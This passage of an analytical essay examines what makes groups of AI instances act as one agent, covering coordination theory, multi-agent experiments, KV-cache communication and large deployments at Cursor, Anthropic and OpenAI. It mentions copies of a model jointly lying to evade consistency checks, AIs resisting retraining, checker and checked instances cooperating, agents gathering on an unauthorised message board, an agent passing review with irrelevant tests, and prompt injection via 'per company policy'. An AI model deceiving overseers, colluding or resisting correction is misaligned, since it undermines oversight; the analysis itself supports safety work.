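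A defender of bandwidth can fairly object that one bit is enough in this example only because the set-up has already given every instance both schemes. An instance that didn't know them would need the whole plan, and all ten would need updates if the plan ran into trouble. But plans are still small. A plan of 5,000 words has about 30,000 characters, or about 30,000 bits at roughly one bit per character. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers takes up more than twice as much.

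The instances could also tell one another what they picked. Like the three instances with rival bug fixes, they would still need a rule, such as joining the majority, and a way to break ties. Ten random picks split evenly about a quarter of the time. If the instances kept picking at random until they all agreed, they would need 512 rounds on average.

Capable instances would probably think of a better selection rule, and a channel with enough bandwidth for discussion would let them adopt it. The most plausible form of the bandwidth thesis seems to be that rich exchange unites a group by letting it build its own selector. On this view, selection is still what unites the group, but an overseer who removed the official selector couldn't count on the group falling apart.

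### Agreement without a channel

The 1/512 depends on random choice, which copies of one model can avoid. If ten copies have the same weights, read exactly the same inputs and always take their highest-scoring option, they will all pick the same scheme without exchanging a single message. (If two options score almost the same, small rounding differences between computers could still split the copies.)

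Premise 5, taken strictly, is then false, because these copies carry out one plan without a shared stage or broadcast. Defenders of the premise can reply that the copies do have a selection rule, which the company gave them all when it copied the weights. *Superintelligence 5* describes something similar in the shop chain Target, where an employee can stop a thief as quickly as anyone acting alone because the company worked out its procedures long before. The reply is reasonable, but it drops the requirement of a narrow stage, since the rule operates in ten places at once and nothing has to pass through a bottleneck when the copies choose.

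This kind of agreement is fragile. If one copy finds a client with no name on file, its inputs differ from the others', and it may switch schemes while they keep using the original one.

Identical choices are also a problem when the copies have to divide up work. If ten identical copies with identical inputs should each take one of ten folders of files, they will all start on the same folder. If they pick at random, the chance that they pick ten different folders is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756. The solution is to number the copies and have each take the folder with its own number. A number from one to ten takes fewer than four bits, and it helps by making the copies behave differently.

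Copies of a model can agree without exchanging messages, and this also matters for oversight. AI 2027 describes developers who ask a model the same question twice, wiping its memory and changing the framing in between, and treat different answers as a warning sign. This check can catch a model that improvises its lies, but it won't catch one whose copies independently arrive at the same false answer. Cutting the links between those copies would not help.

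### Why an instance would obey

The example also assumes that every instance follows the broadcast. Suppose each instance follows it 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random between the two schemes. Each will then choose the announced scheme 95 percent of the time, and all ten will agree only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A thousand such instances would almost never all agree. For all thousand to agree nine times out of ten, each could depart from the announced scheme only about once in 9,500 decisions.

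Neither broadcasting a plan nor sharing more information makes anyone that reliable. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism. After studying it together, the minds discover that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism, and they may want to separate again.

Obedience could come from training, from instructions, or from something outside the instances. For example, a program could reject any file name that breaks the chosen scheme, much as the basal ganglia hold back actions they haven't selected. The instances would then produce consistently named files even if half of them preferred the other scheme. This would give them strong unity of action in naming files, but none in anything the program doesn't control.

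### How instances differ from the parts of a brain

Unlike a brain, a group of AI instances does not have a single body to control, and its members can act in parallel without interfering with one another. A hundred instances can answer a hundred customers at once without a shared plan. They conflict only when they use the same thing, such as a file, a budget or the company's commitment to a customer. A designer could give each of these its own selector, as Redgrave and colleagues suggest the brain does for each set of muscles, and leave everything else uncoordinated. One broadcast stage for the whole group would mostly make instances wait unnecessarily.

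Developers can also start and stop instances. Suppose ten instances vote six to four for the date scheme. If someone then starts three more copies of an instance that voted for the name, the name wins seven to six. A vote among copies therefore needs a rule about which copies count, which a brain never needs for its neurons. New copies also have to learn the current plan, so it has to be written down, not just broadcast once. A written plan can outlast every instance that helped make it, while a plan that exists only in an orchestrator's context may be lost when the orchestrator stops.

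Each AI instance can plan by itself, whereas an area of cortex that detects colours can't. A brain without a workspace might have no deliberate plan at all, but ten instances without a selector would have ten plans, perhaps all good. So evidence about how a brain forms a plan is only a rough guide to how instances choose among the plans they already have.

### When there is no exact number of agents

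Whether a system is one agent or many may have no definite answer. In February 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued the same about conscious experience in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. A single workspace with all-or-none ignition would give a brain one definite stream of experience, but engineers needn't copy that design. A robot might broadcast information about walking to some of its systems and information about speech to others, with few links between the two. A piece of information might also ignite only partly and reach only some of its usual receivers.

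Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, imagine seven processes, three in cluster A and four in cluster B. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches just one process in each cluster. This could be one workspace with gaps or two workspaces that overlap, and no particular number of shared contents obviously separates the two cases.

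These arguments are about experience. Danaher and Petersen treat it as a separate scale from the unity of a group's beliefs, goals and intentions, and think both come in degrees. An earlier paper, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023), deals more with action. It describes a computer in orbit, Aleph, that is in constant contact with 200 robots on a planet. The system presumably has one mind if the robots only relay what their cameras see, and 200 if Aleph only relays messages among robots that think for themselves. In intermediate cases, Aleph's plans compete with the robots' own. For example, if a robot's plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan for it to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the robot follows its own plan.

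Now suppose the strengths of the robots' own plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10 across the group. Aleph's plan wins in 52 robots if its strength is 2.6, in 100 if it is 5, and in all of them if it is more than 10. As its strength increases, the group moves gradually from 200 plans to one, so an all-or-none choice in each part does not make the whole system change all at once.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider three ways to defend an exact count. One is to count bodies, including Aleph's, which always gives 201, but they set this aside because they are interested in persons as thinkers. Another is to suppose that a system changes suddenly from many minds to one as its links increase, much as water freezes. They reply that some designs might do this, but nothing suggests that every design would, or that the change would come in the right place. Majority voting does produce sudden jumps,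 since one changed vote can redirect a whole group, but these jumps affect which plan wins and leave the number of agents the same.

The last defence is that the number of streams of experience is always exact, even if everything else about a system changes smoothly. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that one tiny extra link could then turn 201 minds into one without noticeably changing what the robots do or report. Integrated information theory implies such sharp lines, which is why Koch expects a threshold as a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum. The defence doesn't help anyone count agents by their actions, because the number of streams could change while the actions stayed the same.

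A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay raised a more practical worry about responsibility. A partly unified system might describe its behaviour fluently even though no part of it could stop that behaviour. An overseer could ask one instance about the group's plans and get an accurate answer, even though that instance had no power to change them.

The *Pando problem* is that people may not agree on what to count as one individual. Pando is a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, so each seems to be an individual, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. "The AI" can similarly mean a set of weights, the character those weights produce, a single conversation or all the instances running at once. The question seldom comes up for people because their body, memory and goals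 nearly always go together, but in AI these can separate. An AI that identified with its weights might resist retraining, while one that identified with the whole collective might sacrifice any number of instances.

This affects safety plans that use some AIs to check others, because those plans rely on the checker and the checked being separate agents. Two instances may look separate on a diagram but cooperate because they share habits, without agreeing to.

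An overseer can often avoid the problem by asking narrower questions, such as whether the other instances follow when one changes its plan, or take over its work when someone stops it. The answers may differ from task to task. For example, instances could act as one agent when they spend a shared budget but as a hundred agents when they answer customers.

### What each position predicts

Three separate changes to a group of instances would help to distinguish these positions: widening the channel between instances, removing direct links while still sending the broadcast to every instance, and removing the selector while leaving the channel as it was.

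| What unites the instances | Wider channel | Fewer links | No selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | More unity | Less unity | Little change |
| Selecting and broadcasting a plan | Little change, if the plan already fitted through | Little change | Conflicting plans, unless the group builds a new selector |
| Shared weights and training | More agreement, but only if inputs become more alike | Less agreement as inputs drift apart | Little change while inputs stay alike |
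| No single thing, since unity varies by degree and task | More unity in some tasks than in others | Some tasks come apart before others | Conflict over some shared resources but not others |

Removing the selector is the most informative of the three tests because the bandwidth and selection explanations differ most there. The experimenter would have to use incompatible plans and give the instances different inputs, since otherwise identical weights alone could produce the agreement. Repeating the test with different but equally capable models would also help, because agreement that depends on shared weights should then fall.

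If the group still settles on one plan, the experimenter has to look at how it did so. If the instances started to hold votes, or to defer to whoever posted first, they replaced the selector, and the result favours selection. If their plans converged through discussion alone, with no vote, leader or convention that anyone can find, the result favours bandwidth.

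## Controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents

Researchers have run many controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents, but seldom to find out what makes a group act as one. Most of them vary who can send messages to whom, or how much a message can carry, and score the group's final answer. A correct answer is weak evidence that the agents acted as one, since agents pursuing different plans can still reach a correct answer by voting. Some of these experiments still bear on the claim about a narrow broadcast stage, because they change the links between agents, the channel or the decision rule, and a few also record what individual agents came to believe or choose.

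### Teams with and without an orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. It also gives a figure of 180 combinations, which counts only the four task sets with full cost records.

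| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the group produces one output |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | The agent decides |
| Independent | No one | A final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | Each agent with an orchestrator | The orchestrator checks and combines the results |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate and vote |
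| Hybrid | Agents with an orchestrator and with some peers | The orchestrator decides |

The next table shows the single agent's success rate on four of the six task sets, and each team's relative difference from that rate. On financial analysis, for example, the single agent succeeded on 34.9 percent of tasks and the centralised team on 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent.

| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
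|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting can't be divided this way because each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages then used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning. Averaged over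 all six task sets, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

Unlike the other teams, the independent team has members who exchange nothing and nobody to compare their answers, and either difference could explain its poor results. A more useful comparison is between the centralised team, which has few links and an orchestrator, and the decentralised team, which has all-to-all links and a vote. Their overall success rates were 46.3 and 47.7 percent, so dense links gave no clear advantage, but both teams had a way to settle on an answer. Kim and colleagues didn't test the arrangement premise 4 is about, a team with dense links and no such procedure.

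The hybrid team combined an orchestrator with peer links. With these links added, reasoning turns per task rose from 27.7 to 44.3, while success did not change significantly. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8 to 12.4 percent. This counts against the idea that more exchange makes a group more unified, though the hybrid team also had a more complicated procedure to follow.

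Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attribute the difference to an orchestrator that catches mistakes before they reach the final output. In the latest version of the paper, they distinguish this measure, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, from the rate of failed tasks. The single agent failed at 53 percent of tasks, and the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. Error amplification did not predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

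Their most robust finding is that teams help least when a single agent already does well, and the gains tend to disappear once that agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger current models would probably gain less from teamwork on the same tasks. Discussion also adds turns quickly as a team grows. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and extrapolating from small teams gives about 157 for a team of ten.

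### Agreement among up to 100 agents

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, measured agreement more directly. They put 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents in networks of different shapes and let them message only their neighbours. In one task, all the agents had to settle on the same value. They did so consistently only when every pair was linked, and not in sparse networks, chains or hierarchies.

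The densest group was the one that agreed, but this doesn't establish whether the group needed dense links or only a place where everyone could read the same thing. The result is therefore weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears. Orogat and colleagues used the fully connected group to stand in for a design in which all communication goes through a central environment that everyone can see. In their set-up, an agent can see only what its neighbours send, so linking every pair also lets every agent see everything. A shared notice board could give the same access with far fewer links, but they leave the version with few links and a visible shared state to future work.

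The sparse networks failed to agree even though they had enough rounds to do so. The researchers set the number of rounds at 2*D* + 1, where *D* is the largest number of steps between any two agents. In the fully connected group *D* is 1, so the three rounds it took to agree were the number it was allowed. In one type of sparse network with 100 agents, *D* was 5 and the agents had 11 rounds. If they had numbered themselves, and each had kept passing on the value proposed by the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of, agent 1's value would have reached everyone by the fifth round. The wiring was therefore good enough for agreement, but the agents lacked a selection rule suited to it.

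The failed discussion was also more expensive. That sparse group used 5.7 million tokens, compared with 2.6 million for the fully connected group.

Dense links didn't help with every kind of joint decision. When the agents had to elect exactly one leader, the fully connected group succeeded only when it was very small. When 50 agents had to pair off, the fully connected group had a success rate of 24 percent, while one sparse type of network reached 68 percent, though it had more rounds. These tasks require agents to make different choices, which is hard for copies of one model that see the same messages. Seeing every message was enough for the agents to converge on a value, but not for larger groups to decide who should lead. This modestly supports treating a selection rule as separate from exchanging messages, but the evidence is limited because the researchers ran each configuration once.

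Stronger reasoning may make agents more alike. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) examines groups that search for a correct hypothesis and estimates how much they must communicate for wrong hypotheses to die out. With more reasoning effort, agents tended to pursue the same promising paths, which reduced the benefit of communicating. Some of the agreement in such a group would therefore not come from its messages. Agents that could write whatever they liked often left out failed results, which would have helped the others rule out hypotheses.

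### How hubs and dense links spread mistakes

A broadcast that can commit every agent to a plan can also commit them all to a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in groups of agents and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. They repeated the test in six software frameworks for building agent groups.

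In chains, the false statement spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped groups, once the hub accepted it, it spread to all the workers, in one framework by the second step. In meshes, where agents send messages to many others, it spread through the group within three steps. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some that had an agent to review the work.

The position of the first mistake mattered a great deal in the star-shaped groups:

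| Framework | Agents affected when the hub had the error | Agents affected when one worker had it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

This result is good evidence that the content of a hub can govern many instances. The J-space experiments changed content within a single run of a model, whereas Xie and colleagues changed one agent's belief and then checked the other agents. But the workers had no conflicting belief to give up. Accepting a statement about a data source is easier than dropping a plan already under way, so the result doesn't show that the hub could settle a conflict.

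Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation for *sᵢ*, the probability that agent *i* relies on the error:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) [1 − Πⱼ(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))]

Here *t* is the round and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error. The product runs over the agents *j* that send messages to agent *i*, and *β* is the chance that a message from an agent with the error passes it on. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one sender passes the error to agent *i*.

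For meshes, the best fit to the data gave *β* = 0.37, so an agent that hears the error from one neighbour has a 37 percent chance of adopting it in that round. If it hears the error from five, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 percent. For star-shaped groups, *β* was 0.67, so the chance for an agent that hears the error from the hub in two successive rounds is 1 − 0.33², or about 89 percent. Many weak links can therefore have nearly the same effect as one influential source. The fitted values of *δ* were close to zero, which means agents rarely dropped the error after adopting it.

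A message's effect depends on whether agents accept it as well as whether they receive it. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues acted as an attacker, inserting a false claim through ordinary messages. The bare claim usually failed to affect the final product. With an added phrase such as "per company policy", it succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth, CrewAI. The links were the same and the message was hardly longer, so neither topology nor bandwidth explains why adding the phrase made the claim more effective.

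The researchers then added a filter that breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. The filter kept the error out of the final product in at least 89 percent of runs without changing any links between agents. A broadcast stage can therefore include a check, though the check takes extra time and computation. An overseer who can check only some of a group's messages would do best to start with the hub's.

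A shared stage can also fail because agents ignore what is on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 records of agent groups at work and found that the types of failure varied with the group's topology. Layered groups tended to lose information as it was passed down. Groups with a hub tended to fail in checking the work. Groups with a common message board tended to drift because later readers reinterpreted earlier messages.

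One such group was building a tool for transferring files. The reviewer asked for a way to resume interrupted transfers and for tests that would detect incomplete files. The next agent instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these passed the next review. Every agent could read the request on the board, but nothing made them act on it.

### Sharing internal states in place of text

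Latent communication gives agents a much wider channel than text. When a language model processes a token, each layer stores a key and a value that attention can use in processing later tokens. These keys and values make up the *KV cache*. An agent that receives another's cache can continue as if it had done the earlier processing itself.

In a model with 36 layers that each store 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, the cache takes up about 1.2 million bits per token, though much of this is redundant. The token itself carries at most about 17 bits. Sending the cache helps most when the receiver hasn't seen the sender's text, or when the sender has done some of its reasoning without writing it down.

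*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, in which copies of one model work in sequence and each passes its whole cache to the next. The paper reports an average gain of 2.8 percent over exchanging text across nine benchmarks. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) presents a system that converts one model's cache into a form a different model can use, and reports better performance and efficiency than exchanging text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, lists 18 main methods of latent communication, many of which pass caches.

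Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, checked whether such gains come from what the cache contains. They first made a task that the receiver could not do alone. The sender saw a list that matched four invented names to four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. They then varied the cache that reached the receiver. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

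| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| From a sender that saw the right list | 100% |
| From a sender that saw an irrelevant list | 23–25% |
| Intended for a different question | about 11% |

Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. Receivers given a cache meant for another question scored lower because they followed it, and about 64 percent of their answers matched the other question's list. He and Wu used the same logic when they swapped packets between stories, and the cache test gives equally clear evidence that the receiver uses the content.

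The results were very different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question and solve it alone. In the models for which Cheng and colleagues had enough data, replacing the right cache with one from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems on the task with private lists. KVComm passed on part of the information, but they detected no transfer of specific content in the released version of Cache-to-Cache.

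Later systems have narrowed the channel again. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that sends the cache from only one layer. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can send only selected parts of the cache and largely keep their performance, and *KVMARK* (2026) mentions a method that keeps just 10 to 20 percent of the token positions. Most of a full cache seems unnecessary for the tasks in these experiments.

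The main results in this line of work are about accuracy and efficiency, not about whether the agents' choices became more consistent. In LatentMAS, the agents take turns, each building on the work of the one before, so two agents never act on rival plans at the same time. A wider channel might well make parallel agents more consistent by giving them the same information, but an experiment in which agents take turns can't show this.

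The best evidence for bandwidth comes from an experiment with ordinary messages. *CollabSim* (2026) reports that cooperation and coordination generally declined when researchers restricted how much agents could communicate in tasks adapted from research on human teamwork. For instance, in a task where each member knows different facts about several candidates, most groups mentioned the key candidate less often.

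This shows that a channel can be too narrow for a task, since an agent can't take account of a fact that nobody had room to mention. Premise 4 doesn't deny this. The measures also concern how the agents talked and traded, and some of them moved the other way. In one trading game, for example, agents accepted more of the offers they received. Separately, showing agents their partners' information made them accept more trades in nearly all settings. Access to shared information and the size of the channel can therefore each affect cooperation.

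How much bandwidth agents need depends on what they send. In one task in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows an error code and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Half the decisions are yes, so neither agent alone can expect to be right more than half the time. If both report only their confidence in "yes", each will report 50 percent, and no rule for combining the two reports or choosing between them will recover the answer. If the first agent instead sends the code, which takes four bits for 16 codes or six bits for 64, the second can look up the decision.

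### A global workspace made of agents

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, applies Baars's theory directly to a group of language-model agents. The design, called Global Workspace Agents, gives each agent a different role and runs in cycles of four phases:

1. An attention agent reads the shared short-term memory and any new input, then retrieves related material from long-term memory.
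2. A generator agent proposes several thoughts, and a critic agent scores each from −5 to +5.
3. A third agent, the Meta Agent, picks one winning thought. It takes the scores into account but doesn't have to choose the highest.
4. The system adds the winner to the shared memory, which supplies the context for the next cycle. It then either thinks further or replies to the user.

Unlike an ordinary message board, the design has the Meta Agent select one content, which the rest of the system receives before anything else happens. It also puts a fixed statement of the system's character and aims into every cycle, which gives the Meta Agent a standard for choosing. The residents of Shanahan's village with a radio station had no such common standard.

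However, the competition is limited, because all the candidate thoughts come from one generator. The other agents supply memories, criticism and a verdict. No agent starts with its own plan that it would have to give up, so the design resembles one agent taking successive steps more than many agents reaching agreement.

Shang also wants to stop the system from repeating itself. The generator's *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, follows the rule:

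*T* = *T*₀ + *αe*^(−*βH*)

*T*₀ is the normal temperature, *H* measures how varied the recent thoughts are, and *α* and *β* are constants. If *T*₀ = 0.7, *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 2, the temperature is 1.3 when the thoughts have no variety (*H* = 0) and about 0.78 when *H* = 1. This works against persistence, because the system becomes more random when it keeps returning to one line of thought. The selector that Redgrave and colleagues propose for the brain does the opposite and strengthens the current winner. A system carrying out a long plan might need some of both mechanisms.

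Shang's paper describes the algorithm and the instructions for each agent but reports no experiments. It is still unknown whether the broadcast makes the agents more consistent, or whether a single agent with the same budget would do as well.

### The missing two-factor experiment

None of these studies varies bandwidth and the selection rule independently. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists how agents communicate and how they decide as separate properties of each system, but when researchers compare whole systems, the two usually change together. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for example, a decentralised team has more links and decides by vote, while a centralised team has fewer links and an orchestrator.

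*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) comes close to the right design. It tests 108 conditions, combining four communication protocols with three rates of lost messages, three delays and three values for the number of agents that must reach a target. However, this required number sets what counts as success, not how the agents choose between plans.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* does vary the rule while keeping the messages the same. In another of its tasks, three agents each have a sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and a program combines their estimates of whether a machine is faulty. Suppose a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and all three sensors indicate one. Averaging the estimates gives 70 percent. Treating them as independent evidence means multiplying the odds, which gives (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93 percent. An operator who stops the machine at 90 percent would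 therefore stop it under the second rule but not the first. But these rules combine beliefs, and the study doesn't test each rule with channels of different widths.

A direct test could use ten instances that each rewrite one part of a program. Four data formats would work equally well, but the parts can exchange data only if they all use the same one. Each instance would get different background material that mildly favors one format, so that identical weights alone would not produce agreement.

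The experimenter would then vary two things:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Each instance can send 50 words, 5,000 words or its full cache |
| Selection rule | None, a random choice by the relay, or a majority vote with a tie-break |

All messages would go through one relay, which would forward every proposal to every instance in all nine conditions, so the topology and access to information would stay the same. Under the second and third rules, the relay would also name one format as binding, which takes two bits. In the conditions without a rule, it would send each instance a separately drawn format name, labeled as meaningless. Each instance would then receive the same number of bits as under those rules, but the group would have no common signal to follow.

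The main measure would be the share of the 45 pairs of instances that use the same format, which would average 25 percent if the instances chose at random. The experimenter should score the quality of each part separately, because a wider channel could make every instance better informed without making their choices more compatible.

Longer messages also give a model more text to compute with, so an apparent gain from bandwidth could come from the extra computation. *PACE* (2026) describes controls for this, including matched token budgets, repeated samples without communication, and irrelevant messages of the same length. In the conditions that use caches, the experimenter could add Cheng and colleagues' mismatched caches as a control. Each condition would also need many runs. If about half the runs end in full agreement, the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points with 20 runs and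 5 with 400.

Halfway through some runs, the experimenter would secretly change the format that the relay names, leaving every proposal as it was. If the relay's current choice unites the instances, they should all switch, even though they have work to redo. If they keep to the old format, something else is holding them together, such as the work they have already done. The conditions without a rule would test premise 4, provided the experimenter checks the messages for votes or leaders that the instances introduced themselves, as the predictions for removing a selector require.

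Two extensions would settle questions that the existing experiments leave open. Rerunning every condition with direct links between all pairs of agents, instead of the relay, would separate the effects of dense links from those of global access, which Orogat and colleagues could not do. Replacing the four formats with plans that take several pages to explain would show whether selection stops helping when the chosen plan is too long to send through the channel.

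## Observations of large agent groups in real use

Companies have run hundreds of agents on one project, so the ten instances in that design would be a small group by comparison. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with 16 instances of Claude. Anthropic and another company, Cognition, had disagreed in 2025 about whether to use groups of agents.

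The largest group, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, formed without anyone planning it when the agents found one another on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the group in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Group | Agents | Shared channel | Who chose the plan |
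|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, first design | About 20 | One file with a lock | Each agent for itself |
| Cursor, final design | Several hundred at once | The project's code, plus assignments and reports | A root planner and its subplanners |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | The project's code, with a lock for each task | Each agent, guided by Carlini's tests |
| Anthropic's research system | A lead agent and 3 to 5 others | Assignments and summaries | The lead agent |
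| Cognition's coding agent, 2025 | 1 | None needed | The agent |
| OpenAI agents in July 2026 | About 1,200 | A message board | Each agent, with some self-appointed coordinators |

These groups did long and complicated work, but the accounts of them contain few controlled comparisons. One exception is Anthropic's test of its research system against a single agent. Most of the builders have products to sell, and they often changed several things at once, so their accounts are more reliable about what went wrong than about why a remedy worked.

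### Equal agents and planners at Cursor

In Cursor's first design, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. An agent would lock the file, check what the others were doing, claim a task and release the lock. The file was a serial bottleneck because only one agent could write to it at a time. Agents also held the lock too long or failed to release it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that 20 agents did only as much work as one to three would have.

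Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the delays, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. A narrow shared stage evidently doesn't produce a plan by itself. The file let agents claim tasks one at a time, but the agents had no procedure for deciding what the group should build next.

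The next designs put particular agents in charge. A planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This resolved many of the conflicts, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. When Cursor combined planning and execution in one agent, that agent had too many jobs. It sometimes went idle, did the workers' tasks itself or declared the project finished too early.

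In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and reports once, to the planner that requested the task. Workers never communicate with each other and have no information about the larger system.

This design selects a plan but doesn't broadcast it to everyone. It resembles the hierarchy that Redgrave and colleagues proposed for the brain more than it does a global workspace. It is also some evidence that a group can work on one project without direct links between most of its members. But the workers all copy and change the same code, so much information still passes between them.

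Cursor also tried sending all finished work through a single *integrator*, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. It soon became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. At its peak, the group saved about 1,000 changes an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its own engineering, where the system for combining code changes became the biggest bottleneck as the number of merges per day grew more than tenfold.

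Cursor also required every change to be free of errors at first, but one small mistake could then stop the whole group while many agents tried to fix it. After Cursor dropped this requirement, the error rate stayed low and steady. Kim and colleagues, in contrast, credited orchestrators with catching mistakes before they reached the final output. The tasks may explain the difference, because another agent can repair faulty code later, which isn't possible for a wrong final answer.

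The experiments and Cursor's experience agree more closely on how mistakes at the top spread. Cursor's first simple browser had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the initial instructions. The agents had carried out a bad plan together, much as the workers in star-shaped groups adopted a hub's false statement.

The planners' contribution to Cursor's success is hard to judge, because while Cursor reorganised the agents it also kept rewriting their instructions. Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them. The browser was also far from finished. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that it "kind of works".

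### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Carlini's agents had no hierarchy and could communicate only through the project's files. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by adding a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another.

Over two weeks and for just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler expert, was generally impressed by the code. But the compiler relied on an existing compiler for part of the work on one of those processors, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

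Locks worked for these 16 agents but failed for about 20 at Cursor. The reason may be that Cursor's agents all waited for one file, whereas Carlini's blocked each other only when they wanted the same task. Group size is a less likely explanation, since the two groups were close in size. Several small bottlenecks, one for each resource that agents compete for, may therefore work better than one bottleneck for everything. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and projects also differed.

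The arrangement stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, they could choose from many separate failing tests and smaller programs. The kernel was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Orogat and colleagues saw a related weakness when their agents had to make different choices, such as pairing off or electing one leader.

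Carlini solved the problem by making the agents' situations differ. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could move more files to GCC until it found the ones that caused the failure.

Suppose ten of the kernel's files each reveal a different bug. If all the agents compile the whole kernel, they all run into the same bug first. If each agent instead tests its own random share of the files, two agents that each find one bug will find different ones nine times out of ten. The agents can divide the work this way without exchanging any messages.

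This group is a counterexample to a strict reading of premise 5, because it built one working program with no agent selecting a common plan and no stage broadcasting one. But Carlini did much of the selecting himself, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair. He set the goal, wrote the tests that defined success, and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added external automatic checks that enforced compatibility on every agent.

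### One writer and many readers

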